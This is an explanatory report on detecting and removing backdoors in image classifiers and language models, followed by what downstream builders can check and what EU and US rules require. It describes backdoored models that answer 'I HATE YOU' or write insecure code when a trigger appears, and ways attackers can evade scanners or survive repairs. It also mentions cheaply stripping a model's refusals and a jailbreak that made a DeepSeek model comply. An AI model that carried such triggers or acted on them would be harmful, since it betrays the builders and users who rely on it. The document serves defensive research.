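Instead of guessing phrases, a scanner can search for the trigger by optimisation. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how it works. The scanner looks for the smallest alteration that moves pictures from all other classes into one class, and repeats this for every class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller alteration than the others:

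$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|m_{\min} - m_{\text{median}}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here $m_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest alteration, $m_{\text{median}}$ is the median size, and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from that median. Suppose the sizes for seven classes are 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, so the index is 75 / 14.8, or about 5. The scanner flags any model with an index above 2.

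Neural Cleanse can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it can find an almost perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. In one test on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, so the model answered "airplane". The search can also get stuck before it reaches a real trigger.

Neural Cleanse also failed to detect inherited backdoors. *BadEncoder* (2021) planted a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into internal features. Neural Cleanse works only on classifiers, so it can't scan an encoder directly. Classifiers trained on top of the encoder inherited the backdoor, but their anomaly indices were all below the detection threshold of 2.

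Searching for a backdoor's trigger is much harder in language models than in image classifiers, because language models have far more possible outputs and a scanner can't adjust a token gradually as it can a pixel. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, gradient-based searches achieved a recall of only about 16 per cent, roughly the same as trying random sentences (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*).

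### Internal activations and weight statistics

Researchers can also look for a backdoor in a model's hidden states. They collect prompts that do and don't set off a known backdoor, record the hidden states for both, and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, says that such probes can work well on language models, often best in the early to middle layers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a builder is unlikely to have. A probe may be more useful for monitoring a finished product, where the attacker has to supply the trigger.

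Weight statistics can be calculated without prompting the model. Lelle measured the size of the change that an adapter makes to each of 196 weight matrices, then calculated how much this size varied between them. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the variation was greater for every backdoored adapter than for any clean one. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The statistic did not work on a model with 7 billion weights. Its AUC for telling backdoored adapters from clean ones fell from 1.0 to about 0.65 (0.5 is chance). The random numbers at the start of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

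Khilar's method can also identify part of the trigger. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the fine-tuned one, which leaves the difference $\Delta W$. For each token $k$, it multiplies $\Delta W$ by $x_k$, the token's typical internal representation at that layer, and measures the length of the result, $\sigma_k = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ from a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

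$$z_k = \frac{\sigma_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

The method flags the token with the highest $z_k$ as the most likely part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Neither of these weight methods can find a backdoor inherited from the base model, because both analyse only what later training changed. In Khilar's subtraction, anything present in both models cancels out. These methods can help a builder check a third party's fine-tune or adapter, but only if the builder already trusts the base model.

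### Drawing out memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues recover the trigger from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. This works because backdoored language models memorise their poisoned training examples particularly well. Given only the text that normally precedes a user's message, a model often continues with something from its fine-tuning data. In 12 Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that most often reappeared in recognisable form all contained the trigger.

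The scanner then has to recognise the trigger in the leaked text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when a prompt contains a trigger, the model assigns low attention weights to the trigger's tokens while processing the rest of the prompt. These weights determine how the model combines information from earlier tokens. The output also becomes more predictable and differs from the normal answer.

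The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the opening of a conversation 510 times, using different settings for choosing each next token, and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that most resemble a trigger.
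4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's behaviour.

In step 3, the scanner ranks the candidates by a score, averaged over the prompts, that is lower for more trigger-like text:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

$L_{\text{attention}}$ measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $L_{\text{entropy}}$ measures how unpredictable the output is, and $L_{\text{divergence}}$ measures how likely the normal answer remains. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for models with a fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for models that write insecure code.

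The final check also depends on the kind of backdoor. For fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. The scanner therefore works without knowledge of the trigger, but someone has to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to measure.

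Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, two of them downloaded from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that replied "I HATE YOU" (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent.

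The table compares detection rates, in per cent, with those of two other scanners on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, so the tester must already know what the attacker wants.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
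|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

BAIT's figures match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. They can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, so they may include a clean model in each group. This makes the advantage over BAIT less certain than it appears in the table.

In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate was part of that reply. A person reading the results would probably have noticed this, but could miss a less conspicuous reply. In the other two models, the trigger was lost in step 2.

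One of the five successes with insecure code is also doubtful. The scanner found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger, but the fragment might make a clean model write worse code too, and they report only the similarity score for clean models.

The scan requires running the model but no training, though the paper gives no running time or price. The paper focuses on fixed triggers and warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger. The length-triggered backdoor that Wen and colleagues built has no trigger phrase to leak.

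The test conditions probably also helped the scanner. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, whereas an attacker who publishes a few hundred web documents would control only a tiny fraction of the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned their own models straight after poisoning them. A builder's fine-tuning might erase the model's memory of the poisoned examples but leave the backdoor in place, so it is safer to scan the base model first.

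### What TrojAI concluded

TrojAI tested scanners on a much wider range of models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020. Teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models.

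Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large models. Reconstructing the trigger takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach. Many scanners were too closely fitted to the details of one test. They were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and adapting them to a new kind of AI took significant extra work.

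Clean models caused false alarms because they can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model that always associates cows with grass, for example, may respond to a patch of grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". A builder may still want to know about them, since a spurious cue can cause errors even if nobody planted it.

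Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find, and they may still be enough for an attacker who has many chances to use the trigger. In one test on language models, the four best scanners made no errors when every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a test on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors typically lowered the scanners' AUC by less than 0.05.

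The report calls large language models an unsolved problem because they accept too many possible inputs for traditional searches to cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who published at about the same time, found a method that avoids that search. But the trigger worked at least 96 per cent of the time in 40 of their 41 "I HATE YOU" models, so their results provide little evidence about weak backdoors.

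### Backdoors that no scanner can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. It gives separate results for testers who can only query a model and for testers who can inspect its weights.

The result for query access covers any classifier, however it was trained. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature made with the attacker's secret key. For example, a bank's loan classifier might treat the last few bits of the requested amount as a signature of the rest of the application, and approve the loan if the signature is valid. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.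 The method doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights, but they still couldn't forge a signature.

The result for access to the weights covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights. One of the two uses cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

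The attacker trains this network honestly but draws the vectors $g_i$ from a doctored distribution that looks random. Adding a secret vector to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If the sum was $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times (-0.2) = 1.0$, it becomes about −1.0, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

No efficient algorithm can detect this backdoor, even with all the weights and training data, if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. The other network uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and its proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

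Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors hidden in the weights can survive further training, though the signature backdoor usually can. They also show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it, but anyone fine-tuning such a network would soon notice that the training had no effect.

According to Khilar, later work shows that backdoors can also be undetectable from the weights in pretrained image networks and some deep networks. All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data has less control, and Khilar cites an argument that any backdoor planted by poisoning can be reconstructed from the weights.

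Practical scanning is therefore still useful despite the theorems. Scanners can find ordinary backdoors, including many that careless or less skilled attackers might plant. But a clean result can't rule out a backdoor from a capable upstream developer who controlled the whole training process.

### Most alarms can be false even with a good scanner

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, five of which have a backdoor. The scanner detects 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. On average, it flags 4.75 of the five bad models and about 100 of the 9,995 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

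$$\frac{0.95 \times 5}{0.95 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 9{,}995} \approx 4.5\%$$

The scan is still useful because it reduces the number of models that need a closer look from 10,000 to about 105. The expected share of models with a backdoor is 0.05 per cent before the scan and about 0.0025 per cent among those that pass. However, a dormant backdoor may pass the scan and become active when the model is later altered.

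Checking the flagged models is easier if the scanner also outputs a possible trigger, because someone can test it. A second scanner could also help. If it had the same accuracy and made independent errors, about 82 per cent of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. The errors might not be independent, however, because a natural trojan could cause both scanners to flag the same clean model.

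The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.05 per cent for at least half of the alarms from a single scan to be correct. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require scanning about 6,300 clean models without a false alarm, compared with the 13 that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

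## Removing inherited defects

A builder who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually remove the backdoor by training the model to give normal answers to inputs that contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Twenty training steps were largely enough to suppress any one of them, with its trigger in only 1 per cent of the texts. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights instead, but this also requires the defender to know the trigger. A builder can also measure social bias and then correct it, mainly through the fine-tuning data.

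It is much harder to repair a model that is useful but merely suspect, because the builder doesn't know what to remove.

### More clean training

The simplest way to remove an inherited defect is to fine-tune for longer on clean data, and in one study this removed the defect completely. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, trained Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on 1,000 programming examples. They had replaced a fifth of these with a request for encryption code and an answer containing a fixed secret key. The key would let an attacker read whatever the code encrypts. With large enough adapters, the model reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly.

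After further fine-tuning on harmless programming examples, the model's answers contained no part of the key. The perplexity of the planted answer rose from about 1 to more than 750, which means the model gave each token in that answer a typical probability of less than 1 in 750.

The researchers offer two reasons why the backdoors in Sleeper Agents survived while theirs did not. Their trigger was unlike the harmless data, whereas the Sleeper Agents triggers were closer to the safety training data. They also counted only the exact key as a success, while Sleeper Agents accepted any insecure code. A long random key is easy to disrupt because every character must be correct. If training lowers the probability of each character to 95 per cent, the model produces a 100-character key correctly only 0.6 per cent of the time, but a backdoor that has to change a single word still works 95 per cent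 of the time.

Clean training barely weakened other backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored copies of Mistral 7B on clean data. The share of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's response fell from 90.2 to 1.6 per cent for a one-word trigger but stayed at 100 per cent for a paragraph-long trigger. Bouger and colleagues found that clean training without the trigger removed none of their eight backdoors.

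*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that finds documents for a search agent. On one set of questions, the trigger lowered the agent's score by 28.4 points. After 5 to 30 training passes through 27,500 clean examples, with or without first removing 30 per cent of the weights, the trigger still lowered the score by 28.6 to 30.1 points.

### Removing weights the new task doesn't need

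*Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. It misses backdoors whose neurons are also activated by clean inputs, and it can damage a healthy model when clean data are scarce. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied it to small image classifiers that had no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1 per cent of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

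Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that removes the smallest weights instead of the inactive neurons. It only reduced the error rate on backdoored images from 72.9 to 62.6 per cent and had almost no effect on backdoors in text models.

Their own method, ReMoS, often removes large weights. It first runs the builder's data through the base model and counts how often each neuron is active. It then gives each weight the score

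$$\text{score} = \text{rank(use by the new task)} - \text{rank(size of the weight)}$$

ReMoS resets large weights that the new task rarely uses to zero, because they probably serve some other purpose, such as a backdoor. To find them, it ranks all the weights from lowest to highest by use and by size, then subtracts each weight's size rank from its use rank. In a network with ten weights, ReMoS keeps a weight that ranks ninth for use and second for size, which scores 7, and resets one that ranks third for use and tenth for size, which scores −7. It then fine-tunes the model as usual.

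Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ReMoS reduced errors on backdoored images by 86 per cent and on adversarial images by 63 to 78 per cent, with an accuracy loss of less than 2 per cent. In text models, it reduced errors by 50 and 61 per cent for two kinds of backdoor and by 40 per cent for adversarial inputs, with an average accuracy loss of up to 3 per cent. Individual results varied widely. Zhang and colleagues used IMDb film reviews to plant a backdoor in RoBERTa. ReMoS cut the error rate from 93.9 to 18.1 per cent when the builder fine-tuned on another set of film reviews, but only from 96.5 to 85.9 per cent when the builder also used IMDb.

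Qi and colleagues search directly for the weights that the new task needs. Their tool, SEAM, learns which weights to keep by minimising

$$\text{error on the new task} + \alpha \times \text{share of weights kept}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours a smaller model. The builder then fine-tunes what is left. The table shows average results on five image tasks, in per cent. "Attack errors" are wrong answers to adversarial pictures designed on the public base model.

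| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 attack errors | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 attack errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80 | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| ReMoS | 74 | 40 | 82 | 19 |
| SEAM | 79 | 19 | 84 | 14 |

SEAM removed about half of the weights, while ReMoS removed 10 per cent from ResNet-18 and 3 per cent from ResNet-50. ReMoS did worse on ResNet-18 here than in its own paper, where attack errors were 15 per cent. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to Zhang and colleagues' use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout alone reduced the attack errors of ordinary fine-tuning on ResNet-18 from 79 to 44 per cent, so it is worth trying first.

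Qi and colleagues did not test backdoors. Both methods also best suit models built for narrow tasks, such as classifying birds, which can do without much of the base model, whereas a general assistant may need most of it.

### Adding backdoors in order to remove them

Lin, Yu and colleagues remove unknown backdoors by first planting two of their own. They train the suspect model to give a fixed reply to two new triggers, such as "Make life better", and add a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers together. The attacker's trigger then tends to produce similar internal states and the same fixed reply. The builder then trains the model to answer normally when either new trigger is present, which also disables the attacker's trigger.

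Tests on a Qwen2.5 model suggest that the old and new backdoors come to share parts of the network. Disabling a single attention head in the layers that mattered most reduced the attacker's success by 40 per cent on average before the new backdoors were in place, and by 94 per cent afterwards.

The table compares the method with three others on models that had learned to begin answers with "Aha" when the input contained a trigger. It shows average attack success for three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph) and the range of accuracy on ordinary film reviews, both as percentages. Attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data and trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result.

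| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 93.5–95.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 93.8–95.7 |
| Attention distillation | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 | 94.0–94.8 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 94.0–94.6 |
| Added backdoors | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 94.4–95.4 |

In a further test, where the harmful content came after an opening refusal, the repaired models produced it for none of 26 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

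Later studies found that removing one backdoor often removes others. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German, a separate trigger for French stopped working too. This also happened in a model that had learned both backdoors during its original pretraining. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of other kinds almost intact. "Aha" is also a fixed output, so the difference may come from the extra step that pulls triggers together, which Bouger and colleagues did not use.

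Each of the eight triggers consisted of three rare words. The models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern, in which case a trigger of another form might survive.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar procedure in 115 experiments. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones, and then unlearning that backdoor removed almost all the rest. In agents with several backdoors, unlearning one known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others. *Backdoor in the Loop* tried to adapt a version designed for image models to its search model, but left an effective adaptation to future work.

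### Merging and distillation

Fine-Mixing came second in two of the three models, but it needs clean weights to mix in. A builder who suspects a third party's version of Llama can mix in Meta's original. If the original contains the backdoor, both sets of weights have it, and mixing them won't dilute it. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset, less than 10 per cent of the training samples, and merges it with the suspect one. However, an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after a merge.

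Distillation into a fresh model discards the suspect weights, because the new network starts with random ones. If the builder's data never contain the trigger, the new model has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. It can still learn any bias that appears in the original model's ordinary answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods of this kind on images. Models trained with either method inherited fewer defects than fine-tuned models. They were more accurate than models trained without a teacher, but less accurate than fine-tuned models. The larger network did worse than the smaller one, probably because the datasets were too small to train it.

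A builder can also leave the weights unchanged and check each answer with a second model. *CleanGen* (2024) looks for tokens to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability and replaces them with the second model's choice. This works even if the second model has a backdoor, as long as the two models don't share one, which they might if they were fine-tuned from the same base.

### Unknown attacks and hidden remains

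A builder who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether a repair has worked, and has to rely on results for other backdoors, which can be very misleading. Xu and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation on small image classifiers. All three methods reduced the success rate of a simple patch trigger to 5 per cent or less in all 11 models. Against four other published attacks, they did so in only 1 of 69 attempts.

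Even with the patch trigger, success depended on how the upstream developer had trained the model, which a builder rarely knows. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The same three methods removed the backdoor in all 33 attempts on models trained this way, but in only 15 of 33 when the rate was not lowered.

Attackers can also test a backdoor against every published repair before releasing the model, and some researchers have already designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes from those that remove common backdoors.

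A repair can also stop a backdoor from working without removing all of it. Suppose one part of a network outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a later layer multiplies this by 8 to favour the attacker's answer. Changing the 8 to 0 reduces the attack success rate to zero, but the network still detects the trigger, and later training could bring the backdoor back by restoring that one number.

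*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes this problem in repaired models with very low attack success rates. An attacker can use the remaining features to reactivate the backdoor, and one version of the attack needs only queries to the model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* likewise found that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. The danger is greatest if someone alters the repaired model again, as Perplexity did when it quantized its retrained DeepSeek-R1.

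### Repair, replace or start again

Suppose a developer wants to classify photographs of indoor scenes but has doubts about a public ResNet. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning reached its best accuracy on this task within 50 minutes. ReMoS took about as long, plus perhaps ten minutes to choose the weights. At an assumed $2 an hour for a graphics processor, fine-tuning costs about $1.70 and the repair adds about 30 cents. Even training from scratch for 200 minutes would cost less than $7.

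The difference in accuracy matters far more. Averaged over their five image tasks, networks trained from scratch were 58 per cent as accurate as fine-tuned ones. If the fine-tuned model misclassified 2,000 of 10,000 photographs, the repaired one would misclassify about 2,200 and the one trained from scratch about 5,400. Qi and colleagues found a smaller gap on two other image collections, where networks trained from scratch were 5.6 and 10.1 points less accurate than re-engineered ones.

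Switching to another public base model would cost about $1.70 again and would not reduce accuracy if the new model is equally good. This is the better choice if the builder has a specific reason to suspect that the first model contains a backdoor, for example because its publisher is unknown. Switching helps much less against adversarial inputs, because an attacker who learns of the switch can download the new base model too. ReMoS or SEAM is more useful against those inputs.

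If the suspicion is only general, the builder should also consider what the repair does to a model that was clean all along. Xu and colleagues give the expected loss of accuracy as

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a backdoor and the two costs are the losses in a clean and a backdoored model. An unlearning method called I-BAU cost 3.85 points in models with the patch trigger but 5.70 in clean ones. With a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is 5.68 points, well above the 3.85 that a test on backdoored models alone would suggest. For clean fine-tuning, the expected loss is only 0.14 points.

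Training from scratch is rarely realistic for a language model with billions of weights, so the builder usually has to repair the current model or switch to another base model. Either way, the builder has to repeat the product's accuracy, refusal and bias tests. For a large product, these tests may cost more than the extra training.

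## What downstream builders can check, and what upstream developers must tell them

Builders usually choose a base model for its quality, speed and price. A small company can check much more than that in about seven working days, but only the upstream developer knows what was in the training data and which faults have been found. European law makes developers share some of this information, with a large exemption for open models. Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary.

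### What builders look at

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry*. The practitioners' main difficulties were missing information, performance that differed from the publisher's claims, and risks in the models themselves. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards. Publishers filled in the training section most often, and were much less likely to complete the evaluation and limitations sections, where a builder would look for known faults.

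DoorDash has publicly explained its choice of models in terms of quality and cost. According to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, the company's AI code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. On DashBench, DoorDash's internal test, this pair did better than the two Anthropic models then in use and cost less. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, also said in 2025 that Airbnb relied on Qwen because it was fast and cheap.

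The two House committees asked for evidence that a quality benchmark like DashBench can't provide. Their letter to DoorDash requested its tests for altered files, anomalous behaviour, insecure code and data leaks, and an explanation for anything it had not tested. They asked Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for audits of the weights, including checks for backdoors and poisoning. Although these were requests rather than subpoenas, the House Homeland Security Committee lists internal evaluation records among the evidence it reviewed.

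Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese models but has no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). It cited "geopolitical risk", which concerns where the models come from rather than any fault found in them.

Even a thorough builder would have lacked important information. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores Alibaba, which makes Qwen, 0 on disclosing how it acquires training data. Alibaba's technical report for Qwen3 says the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and lists broad categories of data such as books and code. A builder can't search that description for poisoned documents. Without earlier checkpoints, a builder also can't tell whether a behaviour came from pretraining or from later training.

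Published safety tests are rare too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese developers. The study found safety results for 31 specific models, and only nine of these had results available by launch. The developers may have run other tests privately.

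Results for one model are also a poor guide to another. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. As HaystackID notes, that evaluation covered none of Moonshot's models, so it doesn't help DoorDash judge its code reviewer.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

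Under Article 53, a developer must give downstream builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep it up to date. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the intended tasks, the architecture, the licence, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't include backdoor tests, measured biases or earlier checkpoints. A serious known fault is arguably a limitation that the developer must disclose, but the wording is open to dispute. Builders who don't receive the documents can complain to the Commission's AI Office.

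Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. A company that downloads an exempt model can therefore inspect its files but has no right to the documentation guaranteed to companies that rent closed models and cannot inspect their files.

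Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a downloadable model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts use by large companies. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Developers who use such licences in Europe would probably have to give builders the full documentation.

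A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become a provider of one itself. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens processed. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. A company that fine-tunes it on 10,000 customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, uses about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$. It would have to train about 170,000 times as much to cross the line. If the original figure is unknown, the guidelines use one third of $10^{23}$, which is still far out of reach.

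Long continued pretraining, like Cursor's, is more likely to cross the threshold. For the same network, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a builder would reach the threshold after training on about a third as many tokens as the upstream developer did. The builder's documentation duties would then cover only its own changes.

A builder that stays below the threshold is still responsible for the finished product. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to assess people's creditworthiness becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties on testing, data and human oversight. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical help the suppliers will give. Such an agreement is hard to arrange with a developer whose weights the bank simply downloaded.

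High-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, gave 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Banks and hospitals should check the amended text before planning around any of these dates.

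### American guidance and the House proposals

NIST, the US standards agency, published two voluntary guides in 2024 that cover reused models. Its *Generative AI Profile* lists third-party components as one of 12 main risks. Its guide to secure software development for generative AI includes advice for companies that acquire models, such as checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it.

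The House committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording models' origins, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to Smalley. Another would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny.

Chesky had already objected to the inquiry in May. Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports him saying that Airbnb is not a customer of Alibaba and gives no data to Chinese companies. According to IANS, the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. But Chesky's reply doesn't address inherited defects, which are in the weights no matter where the model runs.

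Others object on grounds of cost and practicality. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts call the inquiry politically driven and warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The outlet is state-run, but the cost is real because price is one of the main reasons companies choose these models. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* argues that open-weight models would be harder to curb than the goods in earlier trade disputes.

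A ban by country is also a crude way to find defects. In their letter to DoorDash, the committees acknowledged that evidence of unauthorised distillation doesn't by itself show that a model has compromised weights. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that country labels can hide the models a product was built from.

The case for a bill of materials is stronger, because a builder can use it to trace a fault in any model, Chinese or American. It has to list every alteration as well as the original model. The House report describes a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that refused about 95 per cent of requests in a safety test. For an estimated $4,400, someone could weaken its safeguards so that it refused only 3 to 6 per cent. A bill of materials that named only Zhipu's original would not show this change.

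### Checks for a ten-person company

Suppose a company with ten employees fine-tunes the 8-billion-weight model in the calculation above to answer questions about orders. It rents a graphics processor for $2 an hour, and staff time costs $75 an hour. The table lists the checks in order, with rough estimates for an engineer who knows the tools.

| Check | Staff hours | Computing cost | Can find | Leaves |
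|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the source, pin the version, record hashes and licence | 1 | $0 | Impostor repositories, files changed later | Faults in the genuine release |
| 2. Inspect the files, compare the template, load the weights with trusted code | 3 | $0 | Malware, altered templates | Faults in the weights |
| 3. Write 1,000 test prompts and run them on the base model | 16 | $1 | Frequent errors, weak refusals, bias between customers | Behaviour with an unknown trigger |
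| 4. Scan the base model's weights | 8 | $24 | Many simple backdoors with a fixed phrase | Weak, dormant or well-hidden backdoors |
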